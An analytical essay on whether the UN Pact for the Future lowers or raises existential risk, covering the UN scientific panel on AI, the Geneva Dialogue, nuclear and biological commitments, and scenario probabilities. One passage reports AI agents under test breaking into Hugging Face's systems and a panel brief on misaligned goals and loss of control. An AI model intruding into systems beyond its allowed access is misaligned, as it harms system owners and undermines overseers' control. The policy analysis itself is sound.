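Nuclear disarmament has stalled. On 22 May 2026, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their five-yearly review without agreeing on a final document. Five more countries joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons between 2023 and 2025, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has.

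### The scientific panel on AI

The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, eleven months after governments promised it. Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The members review existing research every year, but they are not allowed to prescribe policies or cover military uses of AI.

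The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its main warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists more specific findings, including that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, while China has 15%.

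A week later, researchers at Umeå University published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They note that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and published no declarations of members' interests. The panel was supposed to document scientific disagreement, but it presented a broad consensus and added only that no member endorsed every point. It also warned that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on developers' evidence.

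These are reasonable criticisms of a first report, though Tucker and colleagues say they are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. According to the panel's press release of 21 September, the UN does not review or approve the findings, which partly answers the question.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries. The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries obtain, use and govern AI) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Governments probably differed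 because most of them represent countries with little AI industry, which may worry more about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it.

The speeches followed a similar pattern. In the EJIL: Talk! article, three legal scholars found that governments disagreed about human rights and offered very little on how to stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the conference ended with general calls for cooperation, better access and human-centred AI, and nobody took on a specific duty.

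On 8 September the Dialogue's two co-chairs published an 18-page summary. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), child protection stood out among the summary's recurring themes. The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when new co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Center points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

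The panel moved faster. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Researchers had warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. The panel found that all three had come together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty was not evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

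Eight days after the brief, six AI companies signed the White House accord, which includes outside audits. The timing is very weak evidence that the panel had any influence, because Anthropic's chief executive had already called for such audits, and the Hugging Face incident would have alarmed officials even without a UN brief.

### Four versions of the Pact

With the end of September 2028 as the cut-off, just after the planned review is due to begin, the versions might look like this:

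| Version | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | The new institutions meet and publish. No government with nuclear weapons or leading AI companies adopts a significant safeguard because of the Pact, and no large AI fund appears. | 82% |
| Partial | One such government adopts a significant safeguard because of the Pact, such as compulsory reporting of AI incidents. | 10% |
| As hoped | Several nuclear-armed states start to cut their arsenals, or the United States and China agree on common AI safeguards, because of the Pact. | 1% |
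| Access without safeguards | Governments spend at least $1 billion through the UN on spreading AI, with no agreed safety conditions, and the Pact leads to no significant safeguard. | 7% |

These are rough judgements. The record of broad commitments suggests a 5% to 10% chance of a substantial change. The panel justifies the top of that range because it is a specific promise that governments kept. American hostility to international organisations makes a higher estimate hard to justify. Nobody has promised anything like $1 billion for AI access, so that version is unlikely despite its popularity with governments.

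### How the Pact could lower existential risk

The most promising way for the Pact to reduce existential risk is through the AI panel. The panel could publish evidence of a danger, and officials who trust that evidence in a country with leading AI companies could require a safeguard earlier than they otherwise would. This would make a catastrophic loss of control slightly less likely.

The baseline already contains much of this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's co-chairs, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned in 2023. The panel might have existed without the Pact, because a UN advisory body had also recommended creating it, as Secretary-General António Guterres recalled in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The Pact mainly adds a formal link to every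 UN member, and perhaps an earlier start.

The weakest step is getting officials to act. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a report that persuades 150 other governments may change little. A former negotiator for developing countries adds, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), that scientific panels lose authority when their scientific credibility and political legitimacy are out of balance. Officials would have less reason to trust the panel if it softened its findings to keep governments happy, and less use for it if it ignored political realities.

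The Pact could also reduce existential risk by helping governments agree on a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such checks would make a secret programme like the Soviet one harder to hide and an engineered pandemic less likely. But the wording of the Pact's Action 26 closely follows the mandate that the Convention's members gave a working group in December 2022, so the Pact mostly endorses negotiations that were already under way. The least likely step is agreement on inspections, which governments have failed to reach for decades.

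The nuclear promises could also help if they made leaders more reluctant to use or build nuclear weapons. Even a tiny effect would matter, as the comparison with asteroid defence showed. Supporters took the promises seriously. The Arms Control Association's *World Leaders Adopt UN 'Pact for the Future'* quotes Mexico's foreign secretary, who said the Pact was more than "just another United Nations document", partly because it addressed the need for a world free of nuclear weapons.

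However, the baseline includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the five largest nuclear powers already had a legal duty to pursue disarmament. The causal chain seems to fail at its first step, because there is no sign that any nuclear-armed government changed its plans. The failed treaty review in May 2026 suggests that the new promise did not even make it easier to agree on a text.

### How it could raise existential risk

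The clearest danger comes from capacity-building. In the Digital Compact, governments encourage partnerships to "increase access to resources including open artificial intelligence models and systems", as well as training data and computing power. The United Nations lists the development of open models among the Dialogue's themes. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer can't withdraw it. More people could use capable AI to attack computer networks or, eventually, to help design a pathogen.

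Companies already publish open models, and more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so UN programmes would probably add few users who could do serious harm. This is the weakest step in the argument that the programmes would increase risk. They would also be unlikely to create a new rival to the leading American and Chinese developers. Some of the training would make the world safer, because officials who understand AI are better able to regulate it and defend against attacks. A donor could reduce the risks by making its funding conditional on security measures.

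The Pact could also create false reassurance. Leaders might attend the Dialogue each year, conclude that the UN was dealing with AI, and put less effort into a binding agreement. This is most plausible for military AI, since the Digital Compact leaves it out and Action 27 offers only further assessment. But the panel's message has been alarming, and governments have kept using other forums, including the G7 and a series of AI summits. The argument's weakest assumption is that somebody would otherwise have negotiated something better. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two most important parties were moving apart anyway.

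Diverted attention is a more ordinary downside. The Secretariat has lost nearly a fifth of its staff and has to follow up hundreds of commitments, most of which have little to do with existential risk. If this takes experienced people away from mediating between hostile states, the loss could outweigh the benefit of another report. The baseline is what those people would otherwise have done, which nobody seems to have looked into.

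World government is not a serious worry in this case, because the Pact gives the UN no means of forcing a country to do anything. Action 54 is so carefully worded on this point that it asks the Secretary-General only to consider approaches, and only within existing authorities. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others still proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in national affairs, but the Assembly declined to act on it, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

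### Is a numerical estimate warranted?

The Pact meets more of the evidence standard than the Great Reset does. Its text is detailed enough to define specific versions to assess, and many of the earlier policies in its baseline have dates. There is reasonable support for the view that the panel reduces risk, because better evidence about AI failures is much more likely to improve safeguards than to weaken them. It is less clear whether capacity-building raises or lowers risk. The search for harms has covered some critics' views, but nobody has studied what UN staff stopped doing to work on the Pact.

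Nobody can give defensible upper and lower bounds for the panel's influence on American or Chinese policy, or for the harm that extra users of AI might do, so an estimate of the Pact's net effect in basis points is not warranted. The Pact has probably lowered existential risk very slightly through the panel, but whether it lowers or raises the risk overall is unknown. Its total effect so far is probably close to zero.

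The panel and capacity-building both act mainly on the risk from AI, so whether they raise or lower it overall does not depend on how large that risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the panel lowers the risk by one part in 1,000 and capacity-building raises it by one part in 2,000. Together they reduce the risk by 0.15 basis points on the AI experts' median forecast and by about 0.02 on the superforecasters'. Swapping the fractions would make them harmful on both forecasts. An assessor should therefore spend less time estimating the overall level of AI risk and more on what the panel and the training programmes change.

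### What would change the verdict before the 2028 review

Several observations would be informative, and most of them should be possible by September 2028.

| Observation | When to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| American or Chinese officials change an AI rule, and internal records show that the panel's findings changed their minds | Any time | The Pact lowers risk |
| The second Dialogue agrees on a safeguard, with a named actor and a date | May 2027 | The partial version is more likely |
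| Governments create a large AI access fund with no security conditions | The Digital Compact review in 2027 | The Pact may raise risk |
| A government drops a planned AI agreement and gives the Dialogue as its reason | Any time | False reassurance is real |
| Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree on inspections, and negotiators say the Pact broke the deadlock | Before the 2028 review | The Pact lowers risk, perhaps substantially |
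| The panel publishes its members' interests and disagreements | Its next annual report, due for May 2027 | Officials have more reason to trust it |

Interviews held soon after a new AI rule or inspection agreement is adopted would help show whether the Pact was the reason for it.

Other results will attract more attention than they deserve. Heads of government will probably praise the panel at the 2028 review whether or not they have used its work. The share of Stimson's indicators showing progress could also rise from 56% to 70% with no change in existential risk, because most of the Pact is about other things.
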